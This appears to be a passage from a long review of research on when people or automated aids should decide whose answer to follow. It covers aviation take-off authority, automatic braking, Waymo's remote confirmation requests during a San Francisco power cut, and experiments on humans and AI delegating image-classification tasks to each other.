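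Each participant did an extra session without support, which the researchers used to fit the trust models. They could have settled the matter by using the scores from that session as an independent measure of skill.

### Who should decide when the machine takes over

Takeover is a form of adaptive automation, in which the system changes its own level of control, whereas in adaptable automation the person changes it. The drone experiment did not include an adaptable condition, where operators could have handed the reliance decision to the aid whenever they felt overloaded. Other researchers have compared adaptive and adaptable automation, mostly in tasks that involve deciding who does a job rather than whose answer to follow. Their results bear on reliance only indirectly, but they show how much of a burden it is for people to make such a decision and how they feel about losing it.

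Calhoun (2022), in *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*, argues for leaving the choice to the person. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), she found that adaptable automation generally did better on workload, performance and preference in direct comparisons, though she cautioned that there were few studies. The National Academies, citing an earlier paper by van Dongen and van Maanen, add that people who set the level themselves can see a change coming and prepare for it. The main objection, which the National Academies also mention, is that an operator who most needs help may be too busy to ask for it.

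The best evidence for that objection comes from *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues. Students in a flight-like simulation had to keep a circle on a target while managing fuel tanks and watching gauges. In one experiment, a computer took over the tracking task or returned it according to the student's brain activity, measured by scalp electrodes. In another, students pressed a key whenever they wanted the computer to do the tracking for ten seconds. Performance did not differ significantly between the 18 students whose brain activity controlled the switching and the 18 who had the key, but those with the key reported a much higher workload, 73.5 against 58.6 (p = .006).

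Those groups came from separate experiments, so a second comparison is more convincing. Each student with the key had a counterpart whose tracking task switched at the same moments but who had no control over the switching, so the two got the same help and differed only in whether they had to decide when to use it. The students who decided reported a higher workload (73.5 against 60.5), and their errors in managing the fuel were over 40% larger. Deciding when to use the automation seems to have been an extra task that took attention from the others. Despite their heavy workload, most of the students who decided left the tracking to the computer only about 7% of the time.

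This supports relieving people of the decision, but it doesn't show that a machine makes the decision well. In the brain-activity experiment too, each student whose brain activity controlled the switching had a counterpart who received the same schedule of switches regardless of the counterpart's own brain activity. The two groups did not differ significantly in performance or workload, though students with a complacent attitude to automation kept better track of their instruments when their own brain activity controlled the switching. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) reports a similar result from a simulation in which one person supervised several drones. The level of automation rose and fell with the person's performance in one group and changed simply as time passed in the other. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups, even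 though the level changed more often in the first.

Ruff and Calhoun also compared adaptive with adaptable automation in the same simulation, so their comparison is the closest in setting to the drone-footage experiment. When participants themselves set the level of automation for analysing images, they were slightly better at a separate task of noticing changes, but took slightly longer over the images. The researchers suggest that setting the level keeps people alert but takes time. The most extraverted participants chose to let the automation go ahead unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted ones preferred it to wait for their consent.

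Since 2013, the evidence on workload has not shifted decisively to either side. In *Teaming with Technology*, a meta-analysis of studies from 2000 to 2025, Johnson finds that adaptive automation reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance. That makes it better than no such system, but not necessarily better than one that people control. More choice also does not always help people use automation well. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let operators choose how much the system showed them about its workings, and the operators were no more accurate than with a fixed setting.

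The most informative comparison on satisfaction comes from a driving experiment, *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle* (Melman, Weijerman and colleagues, 2022). In it, 24 people drove a simulated car with a slow steering setting for straight roads and a fast one for sharp bends. In one condition, the car switched settings by itself at points the researchers had chosen in advance. In another, drivers switched by pressing a button, and an arrow advised them to do so at the same points. In bends, automatic switching gave steadier driving with less effort, partly because some drivers with the button spent part of the time in the wrong setting.

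Even so, the drivers were divided over the automatic system. Twelve of the 24 ranked it first among four steering systems, but ten ranked it third or fourth. Nine ranked the button first, and only four ranked it third or fourth. When the researchers asked who should change the setting, 13 chose themselves and 11 chose the car. So a substantial minority disliked a system that was helping them, even though the researchers had picked sensible places for it to switch and the dashboard showed the current setting.

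Melman and colleagues suggest that these drivers found the switches unpredictable or resented having no choice. They also cite an experiment in which automatic changes increased workload and reduced satisfaction compared with manual ones, because participants found the triggers confusing or inappropriate. The trigger in the drone-footage experiment was probably much harder to follow than a bend in the road. A picture on the screen showed participants that the aid was in charge, but they could hardly have worked out that their estimated trust in three advisers had strayed by a total of 0.25.

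### Telling people who is likelier to be right

An aid can help a person decide whether to rely on it without taking over the decision, as the arrows did. But the arrows, like the 2007 tally, reflected only past results. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) built a system that estimates whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right in each case.

Their participants looked at a person's age, education, occupation, marital status and working hours, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was right in 70% of the chosen cases, about as often as people working alone. Any improvement therefore had to come from distinguishing the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong.

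For the AI's chance of being right, the researchers used its stated confidence, which was well calibrated. They could not do the same for people, because a small study had shown that participants' stated confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. This is evidence against trying to improve metareliance by asking people how sure they are, at least in this task. To estimate each participant's chance of being right, the researchers first had the participant judge 20 cases alone. The system derived if-then rules from the answers, and the participant corrected any that seemed wrong. For a new case, the system found the ten most similar past cases with known incomes, applied the participant's rules to them and checked how often the rules gave the right answer.

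Similar cases counted for more. A past case at distance *d* from the new one had a weight of 2 / (2 + *d*), and the remainder, up to 1, went to 0.5, the chance of guessing correctly. If all ten cases are at distance 2, each has a weight of 0.5. A participant whose rules get eight of them right then has an estimated chance of being correct of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. The system favours the participant if the AI's confidence is 0.60 and the AI if it is 0.70.

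The researchers tested these estimates on 30 people who worked without AI advice. When only the person or only the AI was right, the system correctly identified which one 76.4% of the time. A simpler rule, which favours the AI when its confidence is above 0.7 and the person otherwise, was correct 66.7% of the time, a significant difference. If the person and the AI were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be right in 49% of cases and only one in 42%. Always following the system's estimates would then give the right answer in 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.764, or about 81%, of cases. The real gain would probably be smaller, since the researchers suspect that people and the AI tended to succeed and fail on the same cases.

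Ma and colleagues then used the estimates to guide people instead of overruling them. In an experiment with 293 participants, one group saw both estimates beside the AI's answer. For a second group, the estimates determined when the AI's answer appeared. Participants saw it at once unless they were more likely than the AI to be right, in which case they had to answer first. This exploits the effect of answer order seen in the experiments with camouflaged soldiers. A third group always saw an explanation of the AI's reasoning, but saw its answer only when the AI was more likely to be right.

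All three groups relied on the AI more appropriately than participants who saw only its answer and confidence, especially when the AI was wrong. The researchers also report better final decisions. The groups did not differ significantly on most questions about their experience, so there was no sign of the dissatisfaction that takeover caused in the drone-footage experiment. Participants in every group still gave the final answer, but in the third group the system came close to making some of the reliance decisions itself, because participants could not rely on an answer they were not shown.

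The researchers hid the estimates from two of the groups because someone who sees an inflated estimate of their own chances of being right, such as a doctor, might become overconfident. But hiding the estimates makes it harder for people to notice errors, and the estimates were wrong in almost a quarter of split cases.

The method needs a stock of similar past cases with known answers, a person willing to judge 20 cases before getting any help, and judgements that a few rules can capture. Correcting the rules by hand may be unnecessary, since it improved the prediction of participants' later answers only from 77.5% to 80.7%, which was not a significant difference. Some participants, however, judged by intuition that they could not put into rules.

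## Aborted take-offs and driverless cars, where time is short

People in the experiments described so far lost little by spending a few seconds comparing two answers, but during a take-off, a few seconds can make a safe choice dangerous. Finfrock (2015) describes how a pilot, Runik, was accelerating down a runway in Tokyo when a red message warned that the flaps were wrongly set. Flaps are the parts of a wing that give extra lift at low speed, and if Runik had forgotten to set them, the aircraft would have been 100 knots too slow. Runik took off anyway, and the aircraft climbed safely. Runik realised only above 10,000 feet that a real problem with the flaps would have triggered the alert earlier, when the engines first went to take-off power. Mechanics later found a faulty switch.

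So Runik already knew enough on the runway to recognise the warning as false, but had no time to work it out.

### The last moment to stop

Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba, analysed a similar choice, whether a crew should stop or continue when a warning of engine failure appears during the take-off run. The standard rule is to stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, and otherwise to take off and then make an emergency landing. V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions. It is roughly both the highest speed at which the crew can start braking and still stop on the runway, and the lowest at which the aircraft can lose an engine and still take off safely.

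The crew must have begun stopping the aircraft by V1, so a decision made just before V1 is too late. Inagaki explains in *Adaptive Automation* (2003) that they have only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and pull back the throttles. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel much like a failed engine.

Inagaki gives accident figures in a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999). Crews aborted about one take-off in 3,000, and about one aborted take-off in 1,000 ended with the aircraft running off the runway or nearly doing so, or about one in three million take-offs overall. In 58% of these events, the crew had begun to stop above V1, and 80% of the accidents could have been avoided by continuing or by braking correctly. The figures show that late stops are dangerous, but they can't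 be used to compare stopping with continuing because they don't include how often crews came to harm by continuing.

### Why neither should always decide

In this problem, the aid's answer is the warning, and the operator's answer is the pilot's own reading of the situation. Inagaki asked who should have the authority to choose between them. In his model, the warning is sometimes false, and the pilot sometimes mistakes a true warning for a false one or the reverse. The pilot also always needs some time to react, and wrong or late decisions have bad consequences.

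The pilot may also be unable to tell whether the warning is true. Inagaki considers two policies for that case. A trustful pilot assumes that the engine has failed, and a distrustful one assumes that it is working. A pilot who is still undecided has no judgement that conflicts with the aid's, so a computer that acts at that point is deciding for the pilot more than overruling them.

For each arrangement, Inagaki calculated the expected loss after a warning appears, which is the sum of each possible outcome's loss multiplied by its probability. He proved that neither the computer nor the pilot should always make the decision. Far below V1, the pilot should have authority. Very close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has failed. At speeds in between, the better choice depends on the situation.

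An example with invented numbers, not Inagaki's, shows how the answer can change with speed. Suppose that out of 100 warnings, 50 are true and 50 are false. The computer acts at once but cannot tell them apart, so at any given speed it must respond to all of them in the same way. The pilot is slower but better informed. The pilot dismisses one true warning and believes ten false ones. Just below V1, the pilot also begins five of the stops too late.

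| | Far below V1 | Just below V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each needless stop | 5 | 20 |
| Cost of each take-off continued with a failed engine | 100 | 10 |
| Extra cost of each stop begun after V1 | – | 100 |
| **Total for 100 warnings** | | |
| Computer always stops | 250 | 1,000 |
| Computer always continues | 5,000 | 500 |
| Pilot decides | 150 | 710 |

At high speed, a needless stop is more dangerous because the aircraft must brake harder with less runway left, while continuing with a failed engine is less dangerous because the aircraft is almost fast enough to take off safely without it.

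Far below V1, the pilot does best because there is time to avoid most of the needless stops. Just below V1, the pilot tells true warnings from false ones as well as before, but five late stops add 500 to the total. Without them, the pilot's total would be 210, much better than the computer's 500. With two late stops it would be 410, and with three it would be 510. The pilot makes 59 stops in all, so at least 57 must start in time for the pilot to do better than the computer.

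In this example, the computer does best near V1 by ignoring the warning, because half of the warnings are false. If more than two thirds of them were true, the computer would do better to stop every time.

The case for giving the pilot authority at low speed also depends on false warnings. If every warning were true, a computer that always stopped below V1 would make no errors, and the pilot's judgement would add nothing. Inagaki's proof therefore shows that no single decider is best at every speed as long as warnings are fallible and people are slow, but not that pilots will always be needed for this decision. The speed at which authority should pass from the pilot to the computer depends on error rates, reaction times and how bad each outcome is, which the proof does not determine.

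Runik's case raises problems for both sides. A computer that stopped for every warning below V1 would have braked hard from high speed because of a faulty switch. But an engineer could have programmed the computer with Runik's later reasoning, so that it treated a flap warning as doubtful if it first appeared late in the take-off run. People know some things about a warning long before the emergency, and a computer can apply that knowledge when a person doesn't have time to.

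### Helping the pilot to decide faster

A less drastic remedy is to leave the decision with the pilot and make it easier. A conventional display shows "engine failure", and the pilot has to work out under pressure whether to stop, as they should before V1, or go, as they should after it. In *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) found that a display showing "Go" or "Abort" was more effective than the conventional caution.

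Such a message can quickly go out of date, since "Abort" is right just before V1 and wrong just after it. The researchers called this time-fragility. They argued that it might affect the pilot's self-confidence and trust in the automation, and proposed a display that would show it.

In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki reports that in experiments with Takae and Moray, people decided less accurately, even with improved displays, than when authority could pass between person and computer. This fits the model, because a clearer message shortens the time people need to interpret the warning, but not the time they need to notice it and move the throttles.

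### Taking over when the person does not respond

Some systems leave the decision to the person until there is hardly any time left. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, describes one for combat aircraft that are about to hit the ground. The computer first gives a "pull up" warning. It does nothing more if the pilot pulls up hard, but takes control and pulls up itself if the pilot does not respond.

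This is a form of mixed reliance, but its trigger is much simpler than the one in the drone-footage experiment, where the aid took over when an operator's estimated trust differed too much from the record. A pilot can easily understand that the computer will act if nobody else does. This arrangement also avoids taking control from someone who is already doing the right thing. But waiting for the pilot uses up time, so the computer has to warn early enough to leave time for both the pilot's response and its own manoeuvre.

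Inagaki also suggests that people could approve such life-saving actions beforehand. A pilot who accepts the system before the flight decides to rely on it while there is still time to think, even though the computer makes the choice in the emergency. This partly answers the objection that people should always have the final say, though a pilot can hardly foresee every situation in which the computer might act.

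The time available varies a lot between systems. According to Inagaki, a collision-avoidance instruction in an aircraft comes 15 to 35 seconds before the other aircraft's closest approach, and pilots should respond within five seconds. A driver may get a collision warning only a few seconds before the crash. Drivers also have much less training than pilots, so an arrangement that suits a cockpit may not suit a car.

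There are reasons besides lack of time to doubt a person's decision to go against an aid. In 2002, two aircraft collided over southern Germany although both had collision-avoidance systems. The systems had coordinated their instructions, telling one crew to climb and the other to descend, but both crews descended. A pilot who considers only their own instruction may overlook that the other aircraft is following a coordinated one.

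### Warning a driver or braking for them

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, applied the same kind of reasoning to cars. A computer notices that the car ahead is braking sharply and that the driver has not reacted. It can either warn the driver or apply the brakes itself. Let *u* be the probability that the computer recognises the danger, *n* the probability that it correctly sees that the driver is not braking, and *r* the probability that the driver responds properly to a warning. Then

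chance that a warning prevents the accident = *u* × *n* × *r*

chance that automatic braking prevents it = *u* × *n*

With invented values of 0.9 for *u*, 0.98 for *n* and 0.7 for *r*, a warning prevents 62% of the accidents and automatic braking prevents 88%. Automatic braking can't prevent fewer accidents than a warning in this model, because the model assumes that the brakes always work and *r* can't be more than 1. This comparison alone is therefore a weak argument for automatic braking.

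The effects of the computer's mistakes matter more. On a safe road, a computer designed to warn the driver is as likely to do so needlessly as one designed to brake. But a needless warning mostly annoys the driver and weakens their trust, while sudden braking may cause the car behind to run into them. Dangerous moments are also rare compared with safe ones, so even a low rate of false detections could make the car brake more often when it doesn't need to than when it does.

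The computer could reduce these errors by waiting for more information. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that waiting harms a warning system more than automatic braking, because a later warning leaves the driver less time to react. Automatic braking can wait longer because it doesn't have to allow for the driver's reaction time. Since waiting improves the aid's judgement but leaves the person less time to decide, it strengthens the case for letting the aid act in the last few seconds.

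A driver who gets used to warnings may also become slower without them. Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005), in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, had 20 students follow another car in a driving simulator while automation controlled their speed. When the car ahead braked too hard for the automation, the students had to brake themselves. They took 1.62 seconds on average before they had any warning system, and 1.29 seconds after getting used to one that worked. When the system then failed to warn them, they took 2.63 seconds.

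The students reacted a third of a second faster when the warning came and a full second slower when it did not. On average the system would save time as long as it missed fewer than about a quarter of the dangers, but the average is misleading because the slowest reactions are the most likely to end in a crash. For ten of the students, the system missed a second danger immediately after the first. Their reaction time fell from 3.25 to 1.73 seconds, so they had become more alert. But the students' trust soon recovered once the warnings worked again, and the researchers concluded that cars need a technical backup because drivers can't be expected to stay alert after one bad experience.

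### Whether people accept automation that acts for them

Operators may come to distrust a system that takes the final decision away from them, as the low satisfaction in the drone-footage experiment suggested. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) asked people to rate their trust in automation that could make decisions itself when time was short. Trust was high when the automation was reliable and low when it was not, and it fell after a mistake.

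It also fell when the person disagreed with the automation and the automation was right. This is a difficulty for any aid that takes over at the last moment, because the aid is most useful when the person has misjudged the situation, which is also when its action will look wrong to them.

Itoh and colleagues looked separately at cases in which the automation took safety action without giving the person a chance to intervene. Trust held up if the automation was completely reliable, but tended to fall if it was highly reliable but not perfect. All real systems are in the second group. They concluded that operators must understand the situation well to accept automation of this kind. But such understanding takes time, which the person lacks in an emergency, so much of the explaining probably has to come before or after the emergency.

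### Driverless taxis that ask for confirmation

A driverless taxi reverses the usual arrangement: the car makes nearly all the decisions, including when to refer one to a person somewhere else. This is called deferral, and it is similar to how software agents ask for help. In principle it makes good use of people, because one person can help many cars if each car rarely asks.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, for example, programs its cars to treat a traffic light that has lost power as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car will sometimes "request a confirmation check" first to make sure it makes the safest choice, according to a company statement that Bloomberg quoted in *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). As the name suggests, a person checks the car's choice and does not have to work out from scratch how to cross the junction.

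A car at a dark traffic light can wait for the answer without causing harm only if the answer comes soon and the car is not in anyone's way. This is true even though the car seems to have plenty of time compared with an aircraft near V1.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there. Fortune (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of junctions, where other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service and resumed it a day later, according to *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), a Reuters story carried by Insurance Journal.

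Many cars reportedly sent requests for confirmation at about the same time. Waymo also said that its cars handled 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, which suggests that most of the cars could usually get through them. But when cars make a very large number of decisions, even a small share of those decisions may lead to more requests than the people on duty can answer.

For example, suppose a fleet has 500 cars, and each needs a question answered every two hours on an ordinary day. That makes 250 questions an hour. If each takes 30 seconds to answer, one person can answer 120 an hour and five people can answer 600, so a team of five would be busy less than half the time.

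When the power fails, each moving car meets 12 dark traffic lights an hour and requests confirmation at one in ten of them, which raises its rate from 0.5 questions an hour to 1.7. If all 500 cars kept moving, they would send 850 questions an hour, 250 more than the five people could answer. But a waiting car does not reach any new junctions, so the queue stops growing when about 353 cars are still moving, because together they send the 600 questions an hour that the five people can answer. The other 147 cars are standing still, and each waits for about 15 minutes.

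No car in this example has made a bad decision about when to ask. Asking at one junction in ten may be sensible for a car weighing a short delay against the risk of a crash. But the delay stays short only while few other cars are asking. A rule based only on one car's situation doesn't account for how much its question delays the others, and a power cut makes all the cars uncertain at the same time.

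To shorten the queue, the company could use eight people instead of five. They could answer 960 questions an hour, more than the whole fleet would send, but the company would be paying for staff who have little to do on most days. Alternatively, the cars could send half as many questions at dark lights. That would reduce the total to 550 an hour and let the original five people keep up, but more of the cars' mistakes would go unchecked.

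Waymo chose to have its cars request confirmation less often, or at least to let them act more decisively. The company told Reuters that its confirmation procedures dated from its early deployment and that it was adapting them to its current scale. It also began updating all its cars with information about power cuts. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Waymo planned to improve its emergency procedures, work more closely with the city and extend its work with first responders.

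The information about power cuts may be the most useful of these changes. A single car at a dark light cannot easily tell whether one signal has failed or the whole district has lost power. With that information it has less need to request a check, and the company can send it to every car at once instead of handling the same request thousands of times. Whether fewer checks will make the cars less safe depends on how often people rejected what a car proposed. If they nearly always confirmed it, fewer checks should make little difference to safety. The 7,000 successful crossings can't settle the question, since they may include crossings that a person had checked.

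Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the citywide gridlock mainly to the size of the power cut and the number of dead traffic lights. That seems plausible, since human drivers had to cope with the same junctions. But it is still unclear how much the stopped cars made things worse, and a blocked street could matter much more in another kind of emergency. Philip Koopman, a researcher on the safety of driverless cars, told Reuters that an earthquake "would have been a problem". He and Missy Cummings, another researcher in the field, want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets grow beyond a certain size. Regulators would then have to look not only at how one car handles a dark traffic light, but also at how many requests the whole fleet might send to staff in an emergency and how quickly the staff on duty could answer them.

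## Image classification with people delegating to AI and AI delegating to people

An AI can decide when to involve a person, as a driverless taxi does when it asks for confirmation, or a person can decide which cases to hand to the AI. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) tested both arrangements on the same photographs. An AI that passed its doubtful images to people was right far more often than the same AI working alone, but people who could pass images to the AI still did worse than the AI alone. The journal version (2022) attributes people's worse performance to their poor sense of which images they could classify.

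In the earlier experiments, whoever decided whether to rely on the aid could usually see both answers. Here, the person or AI has to decide whether to delegate a case without seeing the other's answer.

### One hundred photographs

The images, from a large database of labelled pictures called ImageNet, showed everyday objects and animals. For each image, participants chose among ten classes, such as different breeds of dog, and saw the name and 13 example pictures of each class. The AI was GoogLeNet Inception v3, an image-recognition program trained on ImageNet. It gives every class a score, which can be read as the probability that the class is right, and chooses the class with the highest score.

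In August 2018, the researchers recruited 449 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The task took about an hour and paid 50 cents plus 5 cents for every correct answer. One group of 149 worked alone. Another 154 could press a button to delegate an image to the AI. They knew how accurate the AI was overall and earned the 5 cents whenever it classified a delegated image correctly.

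The remaining 146 also classified all 100 images alone. The researchers later calculated how well each would have done with an AI that defers to the person. The AI's answer counted if its top score was at least 0.717, the average accuracy of the people working alone. Otherwise, the person's answer counted. The researchers call this arrangement inversion.

| Who classifies | Right answers | Right choices on split images (calculated) |
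|---|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% | 41% |
| People who can delegate to the AI | 74.0% | 49% |
| The AI alone | 77.0% | 59% |
| The AI, deferring to people when its score is low | 87.0% | 91% |
| A perfect chooser | 89.9% | 100% |

The last column is calculated from the others. If people are right on 71.7% of images, the AI on 77.0%, and at least one of them on 89.9%, then both are right on 58.8% and exactly one on 31.1%. The calculation assumes the groups are equally good at the task, which is reasonable because the researchers assigned people to them at random.

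The button raised people's accuracy by only 2.4 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .12). Deferral raised the AI's accuracy by ten points. Only three of the 146 pairs scored below the AI alone, so even people who were much worse than the AI at the task usually improved its results.

### Which errors each side passed on

An earlier working paper, *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI* (2019), reports that the AI was right on 98.6% of the images it kept. Since there were 100 images, it must have kept between 69 and 74 and got exactly one of them wrong. If it kept 71, it was right on only seven of the 29 it passed to people, because it was right on 77 overall. People must then have been right on about 17 of those 29 to bring the total to 87.

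People also found the images the AI deferred difficult, classifying about 59% of them correctly, compared with about 77% of the images the AI kept. Deferral worked because the AI was much worse than people on the deferred images and its scores reliably identified them. Of the 23 errors the AI would have made alone, 22 were on images it deferred.

People delegated far fewer of their errors. When the researchers repeated the delegation condition, participants delegated 13.1% of the images. In the first experiment, people were right on 74.9% of the images they kept. These figures imply that people would have got about half of the delegated images wrong themselves, so they handed over only six or seven of their roughly 28 errors per 100 images.

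They weren't choosing blindly, though. Delegating a random 13% of images would have given a score of about 72.4%, and they reached 74.0%.

### Whether people know what they know

The researchers attribute this to a lack of metaknowledge, the ability to judge what one knows and doesn't know. Delegation is easy for people with good metaknowledge, who can keep the images they know and delegate the rest. They don't need to know the AI's strengths, because handing over an image they would have got wrong can't lower their score. Someone who did this perfectly would delegate about 28 images in 100 and score 89.9%, the same as a perfect chooser. The researchers use this score as the upper limit for both directions of delegation.

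People might also fall short of it because they never think of the rule or because they dislike leaving work to a machine. A second experiment, with 453 people, was meant to separate these causes. Everyone rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group had the delegation button and no advice. A second group had the button and advice to delegate every image they rated below 4. For a third group, the computer automatically delegated every image they rated below 4.

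| Group | Images delegated | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Advice to delegate when uncertain | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Automatic delegation when uncertain | 33.5% | 77.5% |

People who received the advice delegated over twice as many images as those who didn't, and about as many as the computer delegated for the third group. In every group, people most often delegated the images they found uncertain. This is good evidence that dislike of algorithms was not the main obstacle. But the extra delegation raised accuracy only to about the AI's own 77%. The advised group delegated more images than the 28% that perfect metaknowledge would require, so their remaining problem was choosing which ones to delegate.

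Fügener and colleagues then compared people's average certainty about each image with the share of people who had classified it correctly. That share explained 65% of the variation in certainty among the 59 easier images, which at least 70% of people got right, but only 1% among the 41 harder ones. People could therefore be as certain about an image that most of them got wrong as about one that most got right.

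People's certainty was a clear but imperfect guide to whether they were right. In the group without advice, people who classified an image themselves were right 43% of the time at the lowest level of certainty, 52% and 68% at the next two, and 87% at the highest. The other 13% of the answers they were surest of were wrong, and the rule can't catch these errors because people felt certain about them. By comparison, about one in 70 of the answers the AI kept was wrong.

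The AI's weaknesses also limited the advice. If people in the third group were also right on about 87% of the images they kept, the AI must have been right on only about 59% of the images that went to it. The AI was less accurate than usual on images that made people uncertain, so a person with a 68% chance of being right might do better to keep the image, even though the AI is right 77% of the time on average.

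People may still be reluctant to delegate. Without advice, they delegated far fewer images than they seemed unsure about. In the group with automatic delegation, people gave higher certainty ratings regardless of difficulty, and the researchers suggest that some did so to avoid having their images delegated. Overconfidence could also explain part of the low delegation. According to the working paper, people overestimated the number of images they had classified correctly by 8%, so the average participant thought they were roughly as accurate as the AI.

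A more recent fact-checking experiment also points to overconfidence. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, more because they overrated their own information than because they underrated the AI. At work, people may also avoid relying on AI because they don't want to be seen using it, even when they know it is likely to be better. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 remote workers to categorise images with AI recommendations. The workers followed the recommendations less often, and were less accurate, when the person evaluating them could see that they were following them.

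Feedback, a possible remedy for poor metaknowledge, made little difference. In an experiment with 604 people in the working paper, half learned after each of the first 50 images whether they had been right. Among those who could delegate during the next 50, people who had received feedback delegated 20% of the images and the others 19%, and their accuracy was almost the same. In 2021, Fügener and colleagues repeated the test with feedback after every image, this time including the AI's answer. Again, feedback made no difference, but participants were right on only about 54% of the images and the researchers suspect that many were careless, so the result is weak evidence about people who are trying to learn.

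### How far the result reaches

Participants saw the same photographs as the AI and had no private information about them. A doctor who has spoken to a patient may have such information, and so a better reason to keep a case than a general feeling of certainty.

People had the advantage of choosing from a list of ten classes, while the AI apparently chose from all 1,000 it had learned. The right class was among the AI's top five for 94 of the 100 images, so with the same shortlist it would probably have scored well above 77%. People would then have had less to add, so some of what looks like a special human ability in this experiment may be due to their easier task.

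The AI's scores were also unusually helpful. Its average top score was 0.769, almost equal to its true accuracy, and the images came from the database it had learned from. Deferral depends more on the scores than on average accuracy. If an AI gave its wrong answers the same scores as its right ones, it would defer a random sample of images, and handing those to people who were less accurate overall would lower total accuracy.

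To test deferral under harder conditions, the researchers reduced the resolution of the images and recruited 299 new participants. The AI's accuracy fell from 77% to 54%, and people working alone were right on 48% of the images. People who could delegate to the AI did so on only 7.6% of the images and scored 51%. Deferral by the AI still raised accuracy to about 63% at the best threshold, 0.50. The researchers identified this threshold after seeing the results, but it was close to people's average accuracy, which their original rule would have used. Almost any other threshold also gave higher accuracy than the AI or people alone.

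So the scores remained useful on images of lower quality than the ones the AI had learned from. But those images still showed kinds of objects the AI had learned to recognize, such as dogs. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with an object from a class the AI had never encountered, which it might confidently misclassify.

### When an AI picks people's tasks

In the original experiment, no one worked with an AI that delegated to them, so people could not react to the arrangement. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) tested the arrangement with people who knew about it.

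The 196 participants each classified 20 distorted images into 16 classes, such as airplane, bear and boat. One group knew that an AI had picked their images for people to classify. A second group received images picked in the same way but did not know it, and a third received a random selection. The AI consisted of two programs. One classified the image, and the other, trained on many people's earlier answers, estimated whether a person would classify it correctly. The AI passed an image to a person when the second program was more confident than the first.

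| | Told that the AI picked the images | Not told | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 84.5% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.62 | 3.35 |
| Confidence in own ability (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.37 | 4.63 |

The AI alone would have been right on only 60% of the images it passed to people. When people who knew about the arrangement classified those images and the AI classified the rest, accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone. These figures imply that the AI passed about one image in six to people.

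Knowing about the AI made no noticeable difference to how well people did or how they felt. The first two groups had images that suited them, so their higher accuracy doesn't mean that they had become better at recognising images. Hemmer and colleagues conclude that the AI's selection raised people's confidence in their ability, and that this confidence made them perform better and feel more satisfied. But people rated their confidence after finishing the 20 images, so they could equally have felt confident because the images had been easy for them.

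The result is more encouraging than that of the drone-footage experiment, where satisfaction with takeover was low. The aid in that experiment could override an answer the operator had already given, whereas here people answered only the images sent to them, and their answers counted. Both experiments fit the idea that people mind being overruled more than having a machine choose their work, but the tasks were too different to prove it.

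How the AI picks cases probably matters a lot for people's satisfaction. Hemmer's AI selected images that people were good at classifying. The rule that Fügener and colleagues used relied only on the AI's own score, so the people it deferred to would have received a run of difficult images and got about four in ten wrong. Fügener's group suggests that such work might be more fulfilling because the AI takes over the routine cases, but the 2023 results don't test that, because they come from a session of about ten minutes with images that people found easier than average. A full working day of the hardest cases could feel very different.

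### Information that helps people delegate

When a person has to remain in charge, better information might help them delegate the right cases. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested two kinds of such information with 240 people. As in the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the task was to decide whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Here, participants saw only the person's age, education, occupation and working hours. They first decided which of 12 cases to delegate, and then classified all 12 themselves.

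One group could look up how income varied with each fact, such as the share of people in an occupation who earned over $50,000. A second group could look up how accurate the AI was for each occupation, age and so on. A third could look up both, and a fourth had neither.

Information about incomes raised the combined accuracy by 1.7 percentage points and information about the AI raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. Providing both kinds of information raised it by 7.2 points (p = .003). Spitzer and colleagues suggest that people need to judge how likely they and the AI are to be right, and that each kind of information helps with only one of these judgments.

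People with both kinds of information did not delegate significantly more cases than people with neither, so more delegation doesn't explain the gain. Income information alone reduced delegation, while information about the AI alone increased it. The income figures also help directly with the task, so some of the 7.2-point gain may have come from better answers on the cases people kept rather than from better delegation. People with both kinds of information also reported more mental effort, which could become a problem over more than 12 cases.

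In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, a 2026 study of grammar, travel and visual questions, people who thought the AI was more accurate delegated more, but general knowledge about AI had no reliable effect on how much they delegated. Lessons about AI in general may therefore affect delegation less than a table showing where a particular AI goes wrong.

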